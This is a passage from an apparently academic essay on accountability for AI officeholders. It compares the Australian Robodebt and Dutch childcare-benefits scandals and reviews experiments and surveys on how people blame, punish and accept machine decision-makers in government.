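Judicial immunity fits Maskin and Tirole's reasoning, because a judge whom every losing party could sue might favour whichever side was more likely to do so. Anyone who defends immunity on this ground cannot also argue that personal liability makes human judges acceptable. An AI judge that nobody could sue for a bad ruling would be in the same position as a human one.

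### How Robodebt worked

Robodebt is the popular name for a programme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Its central rule was simple enough for a clerk to apply with a calculator. The software was not AI, since it did not learn from data or predict anything.

The rule is known as income averaging. The tax office had a record of a person's income for the year, while Centrelink, the welfare agency, had the income she reported for each fortnight in which she claimed a benefit. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) explains that the software divided the annual figure by 26 and compared the result with her reports. This method is accurate only for someone with a steady income.

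Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income during that time. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar a person earns above A$300 a fortnight. Her annual income is A$26,000, so averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight:

- Supposed overpayment per fortnight: 0.5 × (1,000 − 300) = A$350
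- Supposed debt over 13 fortnights: 13 × 350 = A$4,550

She owes nothing. Before Robodebt, Centrelink would have used its legal powers to obtain payslips or bank statements. Robodebt made her find the evidence herself, sometimes for pay periods years earlier. If she could not, the software treated the average as her real income and raised the debt automatically.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Justice Jonathan Beach of the Federal Court wrote that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,100 each. It collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly by taking their tax refunds. Beach also noted many documented cases of people whose deaths were connected to these debts.

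These decisions took effect without an official accepting them first. Robodebt's simple rule therefore had more authority than many AI systems that only advise officials. A government can hand over a decision to a system that isn't intelligent.

Officials had good reason to know that the rule was unlawful. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, had raised the problem in 2014. A tribunal that hears appeals against government decisions repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. In Beach's view, the lack of a legal basis was certainly clear by 2017. The government ended the scheme more than two years later, when it was about to concede in court that a debt based on averaging was invalid.

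### Who answered for Robodebt

After a change of government in 2022, the new prime minister set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel testimony. The former judge Catherine Holmes led it and reported in July 2023. *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, by Rowland, Gallagher and Plibersek, quotes her description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The new government had a political interest in exposing its rivals' failure, which probably made a thorough inquiry more likely.

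Holmes referred public servants to several bodies for possible discipline or prosecution. The Public Service Commission took on 16 cases and found that 12 people had broken the service's code of conduct a total of 97 times. Most breaches involved a lack of care or a failure to uphold the service's values, but ten were breaches of the duty to act honestly and with integrity, and seven involved giving false or misleading information.

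Four of the 12 were still in their jobs and received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion. Information Age reported that none of them would be dismissed. Australian rules limit such fines to 2 percent of annual salary, so an official on A$200,000 could be fined at most A$4,000, slightly less than the average unlawful debt.

The commission had no power to punish people who had left. Its investigators thought some of them might well have faced dismissal if they had stayed. They only had to disclose the finding, when asked, if they applied to work for the public service within five years.

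Two former heads of the department that ran Robodebt were among those who could not be sanctioned. The Australian Public Service Commission found that Kathryn Campbell had committed 12 breaches, including failing to ensure her department sought legal advice in 2017 and allowing a culture that kept problems from getting proper consideration. It found that Renée Leon had committed 13, including misrepresenting the department's legal position to the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. Parliament had to amend the law in August 2024 to remove doubt about whether the commission could make findings against former department heads.

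Neither woman lost a post as a penalty for these findings. Campbell became head of the foreign ministry in 2021, and resigned from a later job in July 2023 after her employer suspended her without pay. Leon left in a reorganisation of departments in late 2019. Bovens observed that officials often move on before anyone establishes what went wrong, and this investigation came at least four years after the main decisions.

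The commission named Campbell and Leon but kept the other ten names secret. It argued that naming people could keep them out of a new job even when their conduct had not deserved dismissal, and that fear of publicity could make people less cooperative in future investigations. This may be fair to the individuals, but the public cannot condemn people it cannot identify, so anonymity removes much of the ability to absorb blame that is supposed to distinguish a human official from a machine.

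Investigators also saw some senior people blame their peers, superiors or junior staff, and many said they had been too busy. The investigators concluded that no single person was accountable for the whole scheme. In a large department, each official can truthfully point to someone else's contribution, so having humans in charge does not guarantee that anyone will accept responsibility.

### The anti-corruption investigation

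Holmes also sent six names to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission in a sealed chapter. In June 2024 the commission declined to investigate. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*, it said that the Royal Commission had already explored the conduct fully and that the anti-corruption commission could not impose a sanction.

Hundreds of people complained to the inspector who oversees the commission. She found that its head, Paul Brereton, had committed "officer misconduct" by not fully removing himself from the decision, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell*. Brereton had ties to one of the six. The commission then brought in a former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, to reconsider the decision, and opened an investigation in April 2025 without Brereton's involvement.

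The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on 11 March 2026 that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, which here means dishonest use of an official position. Neither finding involved a bribe.

- **Mark Withnell** was a senior manager in the department that ran Robodebt. In 2015 he led two officials at the Department of Social Services to believe that the plan would not involve income averaging, although he knew that averaging was central to it. His department needed their cooperation to prepare the proposal for ministers.
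- **Serena Wilson** was a deputy head of the Department of Social Services. In 2017 she left the 2014 legal advice out of a reply to the Ombudsman. She then suggested, knowing it to be misleading, that the advice had concerned a different proposal.

Both officials deceived people who might have stopped the scheme. The Ombudsman was a forum in Bovens's sense and had the power to ask questions, but he depended on the department for the answers.

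The commission did not refer Wilson or Withnell to prosecutors. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) explains that witnesses had to answer the investigators' questions, and in exchange the law barred prosecutors from using those answers against them at a criminal trial. The investigators thought that without Wilson's own admissions, a jury could not rule out that she had honestly believed what she told the Ombudsman. The case against Withnell had a similar gap.

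So the power to make these officials answer questions also made it harder to punish them. Bovens's definition of accountability includes both explanation and consequences, but a legal system that protects people from incriminating themselves may have to choose between the two. A government would not face this choice with an AI system, because it could obtain the system's records and use them in any proceeding, but the records might not show why the system acted as it did.

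The commission cleared the other four: Campbell, two other senior public servants, and Scott Morrison. Morrison was the minister responsible for the proposal in 2015 and prime minister from 2018 to 2022. Holmes had concluded that he allowed the cabinet to be misled. According to Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption*, the commission accepted that he was entitled to rely on his department's advice. In *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, Morrison (2026) welcomed the result as a rejection of key findings against him.

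Two careful inquiries therefore disagreed about the same minister. His defence may be right, because ministers cannot check every legal opinion themselves. But if a minister can rely on advice and the advisers who misled him have retired, the chain of accountability from voters to officials no longer leads to anyone who will face consequences. The Point (2026) reported the Greens' complaint that the scheme's architects had "walked away scot-free". Critics could also object that they had little chance to judge the witnesses, since the commission held its hearings in private.

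### The money

Victims had more success against the government than against individuals. Their lawyers filed a class action in 2019, and in 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million, including legal costs. The government also cancelled invalid debts and refunded the money it had wrongly taken. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes the A$112 million as interest.

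The Royal Commission then uncovered evidence that the lawyers had not seen. They went back to court and planned to argue misfeasance in public office, according to The New Daily (2025). The government agreed to a second settlement of A$548.5 million, which the court approved on 23 June 2026. The settlement consists of A$475 million in compensation, up to A$60 million for administration and up to A$13.5 million in legal costs.

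The court awarded A$35 million to the company that financed the case, about half the A$71.25 million that the lawyers had sought for it. SBS's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* reports about 125,000 registered claimants, so what remains would average roughly A$3,500 each. People who repaid a debt can choose a fixed sum, which the lawyers expected to be between A$750 and A$1,750. People who can prove an injury to their health can claim up to A$50,000 for it, but Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the earliest expected start for individually assessed payments, thirteen years after Robodebt began.

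The inquiry's questions evidently helped increase the compensation, which suggests that answerability can matter even without punishment. But the settlement ended the best chance of a ruling on personal responsibility. Beach allowed the victims to add the misfeasance claim so that the settlement could cover it, and no court had to decide whether any official had committed misfeasance. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) states that the government admits no liability.

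Taxpayers paid all of this money. News reports put the total cost of Robodebt above A$2.4 billion, but that figure includes expected revenue the government was never entitled to. The two settlements alone total about A$660 million. Beach, quoted by SBS, said the officials responsible were "insulated and detached" from the consequences of their actions. They lacked a shared stake in the sense used here, because few of them would have expected to receive a Robodebt letter themselves.

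### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays benefits that help working parents afford nurseries and childminders. Parents receive the money in advance and must pay part of the cost themselves. For years, the authority applied the rules in an all-or-nothing way. A parent who received €12,000 and should have contributed €1,000, but could prove paying only €900, might have to repay the whole €12,000. The Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, accepted this reading of the rules until October 2019.

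In 2013, the authority began using a computer model to help decide whose claims officials would check. The model was trained on past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a risk score between 0 and 1. Staff then examined the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that they were not told why the model had selected a case. The Dutch Data Protection Authority later found that the model's use of Dutch citizenship as a factor was discriminatory.

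Unlike Robodebt, this model used machine learning, but it had less formal power. It chose whom to investigate, and human officials then decided whether to demand money. Other parents came under suspicion without the model, because investigators stopped payments to whole groups of families who used the same childminding agency. Replacing the model with random checks would have removed one source of discrimination, but the all-or-nothing rule would still have ruined parents over small mistakes.

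In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote that it had acted wrongly towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice. That August, the National Ombudsman criticised the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families. The government did not agree to compensate the families until 2019.

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and senior officials under oath in November 2020. In its report the next month, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), it concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, the tax authority, parliament for passing the harsh law, and the judges who had upheld it. The Council of State later acknowledged that it had interpreted the law strictly for too long, but none of its judges lost their posts over those rulings.

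### Resignations, fines and prosecutors

On 15 January 2021 the whole cabinet of Prime Minister Mark Rutte resigned over the scandal. An election was already due two months later, and the ministers stayed on as caretakers to deal with the pandemic, so they seem to have absorbed less blame than the resignation suggests. Rutte's party came first in the election and gained a seat. In January 2022 he formed a new government from the same four parties, and in October 2024 he became secretary general of NATO.

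Rutte's resignation can be seen as an empty gesture, but one could also say that the voters, the highest forum in a democracy, heard the evidence and chose to keep him. Both views have some merit, since the election took place during a pandemic and covered far more than childcare benefits. Some of his colleagues faced longer-lasting consequences. Menno Snel, the junior minister in charge of the tax authority, had resigned in December 2019. Eric Wiebes, who had held the same post earlier, left the cabinet immediately in January 2021, and Lodewijk Asscher, a former social affairs minister, stepped down as leader of the Labour Party.

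The Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for keeping a secret blacklist of people whom officials suspected of fraud. Formally, the minister of finance had to pay both fines, because the minister was legally responsible for the tax authority's data. The €6.45 million came from the ministry's budget, not the minister's own money, and went back to the state, as Dutch fines of this kind do.

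The case for fines as a substitute for human accountability is weaker when the state itself deploys an AI officeholder, because a fine on a government department mostly moves public money around and may deter very little. The fines did establish publicly that the authority had broken the law, and a department might still want to avoid that embarrassment.

The finance ministry had reported its own tax authority to prosecutors in May 2020 for possible discrimination and for demanding money it knew it was not owed. In January 2021, a week before the cabinet resigned, the prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. They saw too little evidence of a crime by individual officials, and the authority, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution under Dutch law. They regarded the failures as a matter for political and administrative accountability.

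Compensation was much more generous than in Australia. The government promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, and it has recognised more than 40,000, for a total of at least €1.2 billion. Many have waited years for a full assessment of their losses, which for some include a home or a marriage.

### The two outcomes compared

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
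| Who lost office | Nobody through the disciplinary process, though two officials faced demotion | The cabinet resigned, but Rutte returned as prime minister |
| Who paid money | The state, plus small fines on a few officials | The state, including fines that it paid to itself |
| Who was blamed | Ministers and senior officials, though two inquiries disagreed about Morrison | Ministers, the tax authority, parliament and judges |
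| Who was compensated | About 125,000 people have registered for a share of A$475 million, after earlier refunds and A$112 million | More than 40,000 parents, with at least €30,000 each |

In both countries, victims could get money without proving that any individual was to blame, and the state could compensate people harmed by an AI officeholder in the same way. Officials were removed or personally punished much less than the usual defence of human officials suggests. Australia demoted a few people and let the rest retire. In the Netherlands, the government resigned collectively, but its most senior politician stayed in power.

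The inquiries were better at making people explain themselves. Ministers and officials had to answer hostile questions under oath, and their answers showed who had known what, and when. Neither inquiry blamed front-line employees for failures that their superiors had caused, although some senior Australians tried to. An inquiry into an AI system could examine its records in far more detail than any official's memory. But the Australian investigators spent much of their effort finding out whether people had lied, and for that they relied on witnesses who knew about the lies.

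Human officials also gave warnings that neither computer system could have given. Palmen wrote her memo, Australian tribunal members rejected debts, and the Public Service Commission praised junior staff who had raised concerns. A capable AI system might one day notice and report that its instructions were unlawful. In these cases, however, senior people ignored the warnings, so a better source of warnings would not have been enough.

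Two scandals are weak evidence of how accountable officials usually are. Both became famous because something went badly wrong, and nobody has counted the schemes that officials quietly dropped for fear of an inquiry or a lawsuit. Also, most of the people involved were politicians and civil servants who ran benefits, not independent technocrats such as central bankers, who have stronger legal protection.

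The cases also cannot show how people would react if an AI system had made the decisions on its own authority. In both countries, humans had chosen and defended the rules, so the public had someone to blame. Experiments, unlike inquiries, can vary whether a person or a machine makes the same harmful decision.

The selection may also be biased in the opposite direction. These victims lived in wealthy democracies with independent courts and had the help of persistent lawyers, journalists and members of parliament, yet they still waited years for an answer. Where an automated scheme harms people without such help, there may never be an inquiry, and the officials responsible may face even fewer consequences than the officials in these two cases.

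## Experiments on blame and punishment when a machine decides

A minister who hands decisions to an AI officeholder may be able to blame the machine, unlike the ministers in the Australian and Dutch scandals. Researchers have tested this kind of excuse by describing the same harm to different people and randomly varying whether a human or a machine was involved. Their results bear on blame absorption, the feature of human technocrats that depends most on how the public reacts.

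### Delegating a decision to a machine

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, ran a laboratory experiment with 149 people at a German university. Each participant had five minutes to solve ten logic puzzles, and then chose whether her own answers or a delegate's would count. One answer, picked at random, determined whether a stranger received extra money. The participant had nothing to gain. For 76 people the delegate was another participant, and for 73 it was an algorithm that made mistakes as often as the people in the room.

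Participants could then raise or cut the pay of the person whose choice had affected them, by up to 40 units worth ten cents each. They named an amount for every possible case before learning what had happened. On average they gave a reward even when the answer was wrong:

| Delegate on offer | Reward if her own answer was wrong | Reward if the delegate's answer was wrong | Gain from delegating |
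|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 7.29 | 8.26 | 0.97 |
| Algorithm | 8.53 | 12.96 | 4.43 |

The gain of 4.43 from delegating to the algorithm was only just significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.041), and the gain from delegating to a person was far from significant. When the answer was right, delegating to either made no significant difference.

Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may help people evade punishment, but their evidence is weak. They test the gain from delegating to an algorithm and the gain from delegating to a human separately, and do not report a test of whether the first is larger. Their p-values imply that the two gains differ by about 3.5 units with a standard error of about 2.7, so chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in five. The sum at stake was also small, about 44 cents in a session that paid €13.50 on average.

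The participants did not seem to expect any leniency. Among those offered the algorithm, 56 percent delegated, compared with 46 percent of those offered a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People delegated mainly when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles. Feier and colleagues find this reassuring, but they warn that people may start using machines to avoid blame once the leniency becomes widely known.

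### Following a machine's advice

A judge who consults a risk score still makes the decision herself, but legal scholars such as Harry Surden worry that the score will distort it. Following the score is safer for her, because she can blame it if it is wrong, but if she overrides a correct score she has to explain why she ignored it.

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, tested whether the public assigns blame in this way. They preregistered two experiments, publishing their hypotheses before analysing the data. Participants read about a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drives drunk again and kills a pedestrian. In some versions the judge decided alone. In others she had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both, and had either followed a recommendation of probation or rejected one of prison.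 Participants rated her blame from 1 to 10.

The first experiment combined two American samples of 923 and 1,842 people. Participants blamed a judge who followed the algorithm's advice more than one who decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale, or about 0.8 of a point. Rejecting the advice raised blame by 6 percent. Across all types of advice, the increases ranged from 0.16 to 0.28 standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small. A probation officer's advice had about the same effect as an algorithm's. When the judge had followed the algorithm, participants blamed it too, but they did not blame the judge any less. None of the advice changed how likely they were to vote for her.

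In the second experiment, with 1,423 people, neither following nor rejecting the algorithm had a significant effect on blame. The increases in the first experiment may therefore be unreliable, but neither experiment found that following an algorithm protected the judge from blame.

The second experiment also suggests why it might not. Many participants thought a judge who had followed the algorithm should have relied more on her own judgement, and these participants blamed her more than the others did. One commented that judges "hold the office". Ozer and colleagues caution that this part of their analysis is not very robust. They found that when the judge rejected the algorithm, the participants who trusted experts most blamed her about 33 percent more than those who trusted experts least. An official may therefore face criticism from different people whether she follows the algorithm or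 rejects it.

Participants who rate blame in a story spend no money, and people do not always act on their stated opinions. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, therefore used real money. Sixty people chose between keeping £4 and keeping £2.40 while £1.60 went to a carbon-offset charity. Some of them first read advice to take the selfish or the generous option, written either by a person or by OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Then 633 people, a representative sample of Americans, could spend some of their own bonus on fining these decision-makers. Every 4p an evaluator spent took 12p from the person being fined. The researchers carried out the choices of one evaluator in ten.

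Evaluators would have fined a selfish person 65p on average if she had received no advice. The fine fell to 52p if she had been advised to be selfish, whether the advice came from a human or GPT-4. If she had ignored advice to be generous, the fine rose to 75p with a human adviser and 72p with GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. The sample was large enough to make this a fairly convincing negative result. For selfish advice, a difference of more than about 4p between human and machine advisers is unlikely.

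Leib and colleagues expected AI advice to be a weaker excuse than human advice, and the evaluators' opinions leaned slightly that way. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is), selfish people who had followed a human's advice scored 38, and those who had followed GPT-4's scored 36. But the evaluators did not pay to act on this difference.

Bad advice therefore reduced the fine by a fifth in this experiment, but it did not help the judge in the probation experiments. This is probably because the judge has a professional duty to decide for herself, unlike an anonymous person dividing £4.

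Some real judges may still believe that an algorithm will protect them from blame. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky by the economist Alex Albright, who found that a lenient recommendation made a lenient decision about 50 percent more likely in borderline cases. She suggests that judges expect part of the blame to fall on the recommendation if a released defendant later offends. Ozer and colleagues also mention a school therapist who said he would be unlikely to overrule an AI system's warning that a student was suicidal, because he could be held liable. If officials overestimate the protection, they may defer to machines too much even though the public would not excuse them for it.

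### Whether people blame the machine

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) asked 628 people across three studies about harm that a human and a machine had each independently contributed to. The stories involved automated driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants gave more blame to an agent that had broken the rules than to one that had followed them, and they judged machines as severely as humans. In the third study, the more blame they gave to one agent, the less they gave to the other.

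*Algorithmic Discrimination Elicits Less Desire for Moral Punishment than Human Discrimination* (Xu, Yu and Peng, 2022) reports six experiments in China in which people wanted to punish discrimination less when an algorithm was responsible than when a person was. In the first, 172 people read about a married couple with equal incomes and equal shares of their assets. The bank gave one spouse a credit limit of 50,000 yuan and the other 30,000. On a seven-point scale, the desire to punish averaged 5.29 when a bank employee had set the limits and 4.97 when an algorithm had. That difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.073), but the other five experiments, which also covered discrimination by education, ethnicity and age, found the same pattern.

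Xu and colleagues suggest that people think an algorithm deserves less punishment because they believe it lacks free will and could not have chosen differently. In two of the experiments, the researchers changed participants' beliefs about free will and found support for this explanation.

But 4.97 is above the middle of the scale, so participants on average leaned towards punishing the algorithm. One of the three questions that made up the score also asked whether the employee or algorithm should have to repair the damage, and a person could agree with that without wanting anyone to suffer.

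*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, by Lima, Cha and colleagues, reports two larger studies with 3,559 participants in total. Participants wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not think these agents had mental states, and they doubted that punishment would deter the agents or serve as retribution. They were also unwilling to let the agents own assets or live independently, without which a fine or a prison sentence makes little sense. According to *Till I can get my satisfaction*, a review of this research by Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), the participants mainly saw punishment as a way to reform the system, which for a machine amounts to correcting it.

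### Whether punishing a machine satisfies anyone

People are willing to blame machines, which suggests that they could blame an AI officeholder after a failure. But an officeholder absorbs blame only if people also feel that condemning it settles the matter, and condemning a machine seems less likely to give them that feeling.

The best evidence is Eng and Yam's *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm, but Not of Experiencing Punishment* (2026). In a pilot study, people judged that machines could do wrong and punished them for it. In the first of four further studies, people felt less satisfied that justice had been done after punishing a machine than after punishing a human. The second and third studies reproduced only some of these findings, and Eng and Yam conclude that punishing machines does not consistently restore a sense of justice.

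Their fourth study examined two possible reasons. Punishment may satisfy people because it tells an offender that she did wrong, or because it makes her suffer. A machine that neither understands the message nor suffers would be a poor target on both counts. That fits the retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a wrong but find no suitable target.

The comparison somewhat favors human officials because it assumes that people get to punish them. Robodebt's victims mostly did not, so their practical alternative to punishing a machine was punishing almost nobody. People who get less satisfaction from punishing a machine may also still get some.

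People may also punish machines on impulse and reconsider later. Ungless and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. Participants were willing to give up part of their own reward to reduce the computer's, although they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer. Similarly, a public that demanded the deletion of an AI regulator might later feel that deleting it had resolved nothing.

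When people have no satisfying target for their anger, they can take it out on others who did nothing wrong. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, residents attacked other self-driving cars and harassed passengers who had no connection with her death, as Feier and colleagues recount. If the public could not get satisfaction from an AI officeholder, people might turn on the agency's front-desk staff, as the nearest humans available. Eng and Yam investigated whether dissatisfaction leads people to turn on innocent bystanders. The Arizona attacks may have had other causes, however, such as fear of the cars.

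The most practical substitute is to punish the developer or the agency, but it is far from clear whether this would satisfy people. Ungless and colleagues quote the legal scholar Christina Mulligan's view that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from a source other than the apparent cause of their suffering. They warn of a "satisfaction gap" between what the law does to an AI system, or to someone in its place, and what the public wants. They also stress that there is little research on the size of this gap. Making developers liable may work well for compensation and deterrence but still leave people's desire for satisfaction unmet.

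### The person who works beside the machine

A government could keep a human next to the AI system to take the blame. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, tested how much responsibility people would assign to that person. In four studies, participants read about a bank employee who handled loan applications with either an AI system or another employee. The team made a serious or minor mistake, and participants were not told which member had caused it. They used sliders to divide 100 points of responsibility between the two, and in some versions imagined themselves as the first employee.

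| Study | Participants | Mistake | Whose responsibility | Points with an AI partner | Points with a human partner | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 302 | Discrimination | Own | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 602 | Falsified finances | An employee's | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | (same) | Filing error | An employee's | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 296 | Loans too large to repay | Own | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
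| 4 | 601 | Discrimination | An employee's | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | (same) | Discrimination | Own | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

In every version, participants held the human more responsible when the human worked with an AI system than with another person, even when they were judging themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this mainly to perceived autonomy. People see the AI as working within limits that others have set, so they expect the human to question its output and take charge. In the second study, perceived autonomy accounted for 5.3 points of the average 12.2-point gap. The effect seems reliable in scenarios of this kind, although the researchers did not preregister the studies and all four concern bank loans.

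The person in these stories resembles the moral crumple zone, the operator who takes the blame for a failure she could do little to prevent. But although the individual human carried more blame when working with an AI system, humans as a group carried less. Two human team members carry all 100 points between them, while in the second study the AI system took about 35 points and the remaining human 65. This shift of blame to the AI system may help to explain some earlier research, described by Feier and colleagues, which found that people fault a human who monitors an AI system less than one who works without AI.

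Suppose two human supervisors at an agency approve a bank closure that turns out to be a mistake. If an AI system had replaced one of them, the other would face more criticism than with a human colleague, while about a third of the responsibility would go to something that cannot resign, apologise or pay damages.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears once the experiments are sorted by what the machine did and how participants could respond.

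| Study | What the machine did | Real money at stake | What participants decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feier and colleagues | Its answer took effect | Yes | A reward or penalty for the person who delegated |
| Leib and colleagues | Advised | Yes | A fine for the person it advised |
| Ozer and colleagues | Advised | No | Separate blame ratings |
| Meier and colleagues | Acted independently | No | Blame for the human and the machine |
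| Xu and colleagues | Decided | No | Desire to punish the human or the machine |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Worked in a team | No | A division of responsibility |

The machine's role probably matters most. In the experiments by Leib's and Ozer's teams, a person made the final decision, and using a machine gave her no special protection. In the experiment by Feier's team, the machine's answer took effect, and the person who had delegated received some leniency. In the study by Meier's team, where the human and the machine acted independently, blame for the machine reduced blame for the human. It did not do so in the story about the judge, who made the decision. An AI officeholder decides, so delegation is the closer comparison, but the evidence on delegation is also the weakest, since it rests on one small experiment with a borderline result.

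The pattern that Nyilasy's team found could also change when an AI system has real discretion. If people hold the human more responsible because the AI seems constrained, they might put less blame on the humans around an AI with enough autonomy to run a central bank.

The kind of wrongdoing also differed. Feier's participants could fail a stranger only by making an honest mistake on a puzzle, and they received rewards even when they did. Leib's decision-makers had kept money that could have gone to charity. Evaluators had a clear reason to punish them, and the source of the advice did little to change that.

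Small differences in blame can disappear when punishing someone costs money. The evaluators who rated GPT-4's followers as slightly more responsible did not fine them more, perhaps because a gap of two points in 100 was not worth paying for. The gap of about a third of a point that Xu's team found in their first experiment might vanish in the same way. But people can often condemn a failure publicly for free, for example by posting an angry message. Surveys may therefore be the better guide to how much outrage a failure would cause, while experiments with costly punishment are more informative about whether people would go to court or give up an evening to protest.

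How participants give their answers can also create or hide a shift in blame. When a slider divides 100 points between the human and the machine, every point the machine gains comes from the human. Separate ratings let blame for both rise together, as happened when the judge followed the algorithm. Studies that use sliders can show who people think is more responsible, but not whether adding a machine makes people less angry with the human.

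Another likely cause is how human the machine seems. Xu's team found that people wanted to punish an algorithm more when it appeared more human, or when they tended to see human qualities in things. Yam, Goh and colleagues (2022) report in *When your boss is a robot* that workers are also more spiteful towards robot supervisors that seem more human. Feier's team deliberately gave their algorithm no name, voice or picture, and Leib's team told evaluators that GPT-4 predicts the next word much as a phone does. A language model that held a public post and defended its decisions in fluent conversation would seem far more human than either system. It would probably attract more blame, some of which might otherwise have fallen on the minister who appointed it.

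### How far the results apply to public officials

Only Ozer's team studied a public official, and their story covers just one kind of error, releasing someone who goes on to offend. The opposite error, imprisoning someone who would not have offended, rarely causes a scandal because nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. An AI judge might therefore be blamed less for being too harsh than for being too lenient. Elected judges in Pennsylvania seem to have responded to the same imbalance, giving longer sentences as elections approached.

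The stakes were also tiny compared with those of government decisions. Leib's selfish decision-makers cost a charity £1.60, far less than the average Robodebt demand. Participants judged strangers in a few minutes, usually from a few sentences, whereas the public judged Robodebt over years as inquiries uncovered new evidence. The public may at first forgive a minister whose AI regulator fails, then condemn her when it emerges that her department had ignored a warning. An experiment that ends after one story cannot detect such a change.

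A minister or an elected judge can lose office when voters turn against her, but public anger reaches a Fed governor mainly through the president and Congress. For technocrats, a better experiment would study how legislators and ministers treat an agency head who relied on a machine, since they can change her job or her agency's powers.

Apology and resignation are central to blame absorption, yet most of these experiments look only at what people think of a wrongdoer or do to one. A human official can admit a mistake, explain it and resign, and Tucker's argument about legitimacy depends on whether the public then trusts the institution again. Researchers could test this by comparing an AI system's apology for a wrongful bank closure with a minister's apology on its behalf. They would need to measure both blame and trust in the agency afterwards.

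The case that matters most for AI officeholders would also be simple to study. One group would read about a minister who appoints a human regulator, and another about a minister who installs an AI system with the same powers and record. In both stories the regulator wrongly closes a bank, and participants rate the minister. The German result suggests people would be more lenient towards the minister who chose the machine. But the results on judges suggest she would get no such benefit, at least if people think bank supervision is a job she should not have delegated.

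## Surveys and survey experiments on whether people accept AI in government

The experiments on blame test how people react after a machine has done harm. Other researchers ask whether people would give an AI system power over them in the first place, and a few vary whether anyone can check, challenge or reverse what it does. Their results help show whether the public rejects AI officeholders, and whether a lack of accountability is the reason.

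### Deciding and assisting

In April 2019 two researchers in Germany, Starke and Lünich, gave 572 people a description of how the European Union divides up its annual budget. In one version EU politicians decided alone, in another an AI system did, and in a third the system proposed a budget and the politicians passed it. The budget was identical in all three. Participants rated the process and the result on five-point scales, and the table shows the differences from the version in which politicians decided alone.

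| What participants rated | AI decided alone | AI proposed, politicians passed |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part | −0.49 | −0.26 |
| Fairness of the process | −0.35 | No clear difference |
| Likelihood of achieving the budget's goals | −0.22 | No clear difference |
| Agreement with the decision | −0.35 | No clear difference |

People agreed less with the same budget when an AI system had chosen it, so they evidently cared about more than the result. But they also thought the AI less likely to achieve the budget's goals, which suggests that some doubted its competence. The politicians' process scored low too, at 1.90 out of 5, for letting citizens take part. The participants were volunteers, and about 60 percent had a higher education.

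*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites this experiment as evidence that people find AI more legitimate when it supports human decision-makers than when it replaces them. Later surveys found similar attitudes. *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government* (König, 2022) surveyed 1,115 Germans about six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to making decisions in politicians' place and standing for election. Average support was above the midpoint of the scale only for routine administrative work, and it generally fell as the AI's authority grew. About 10 percent of respondents were at least neutral about handing high-level politics to AI.

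In *Democracy by algorithm*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) asked people in the UK and Japan two similar questions in November 2024. They answered on a scale from 1 ("do not support at all") to 5 ("support completely").

| Average support for | UK (990 people) | Japan (2,117 people) |
|---|---|---|
| AI helping members of parliament to make better decisions | 2.12 | 2.48 |
| AI or robots making decisions for politicians | 1.40 | 2.21 |

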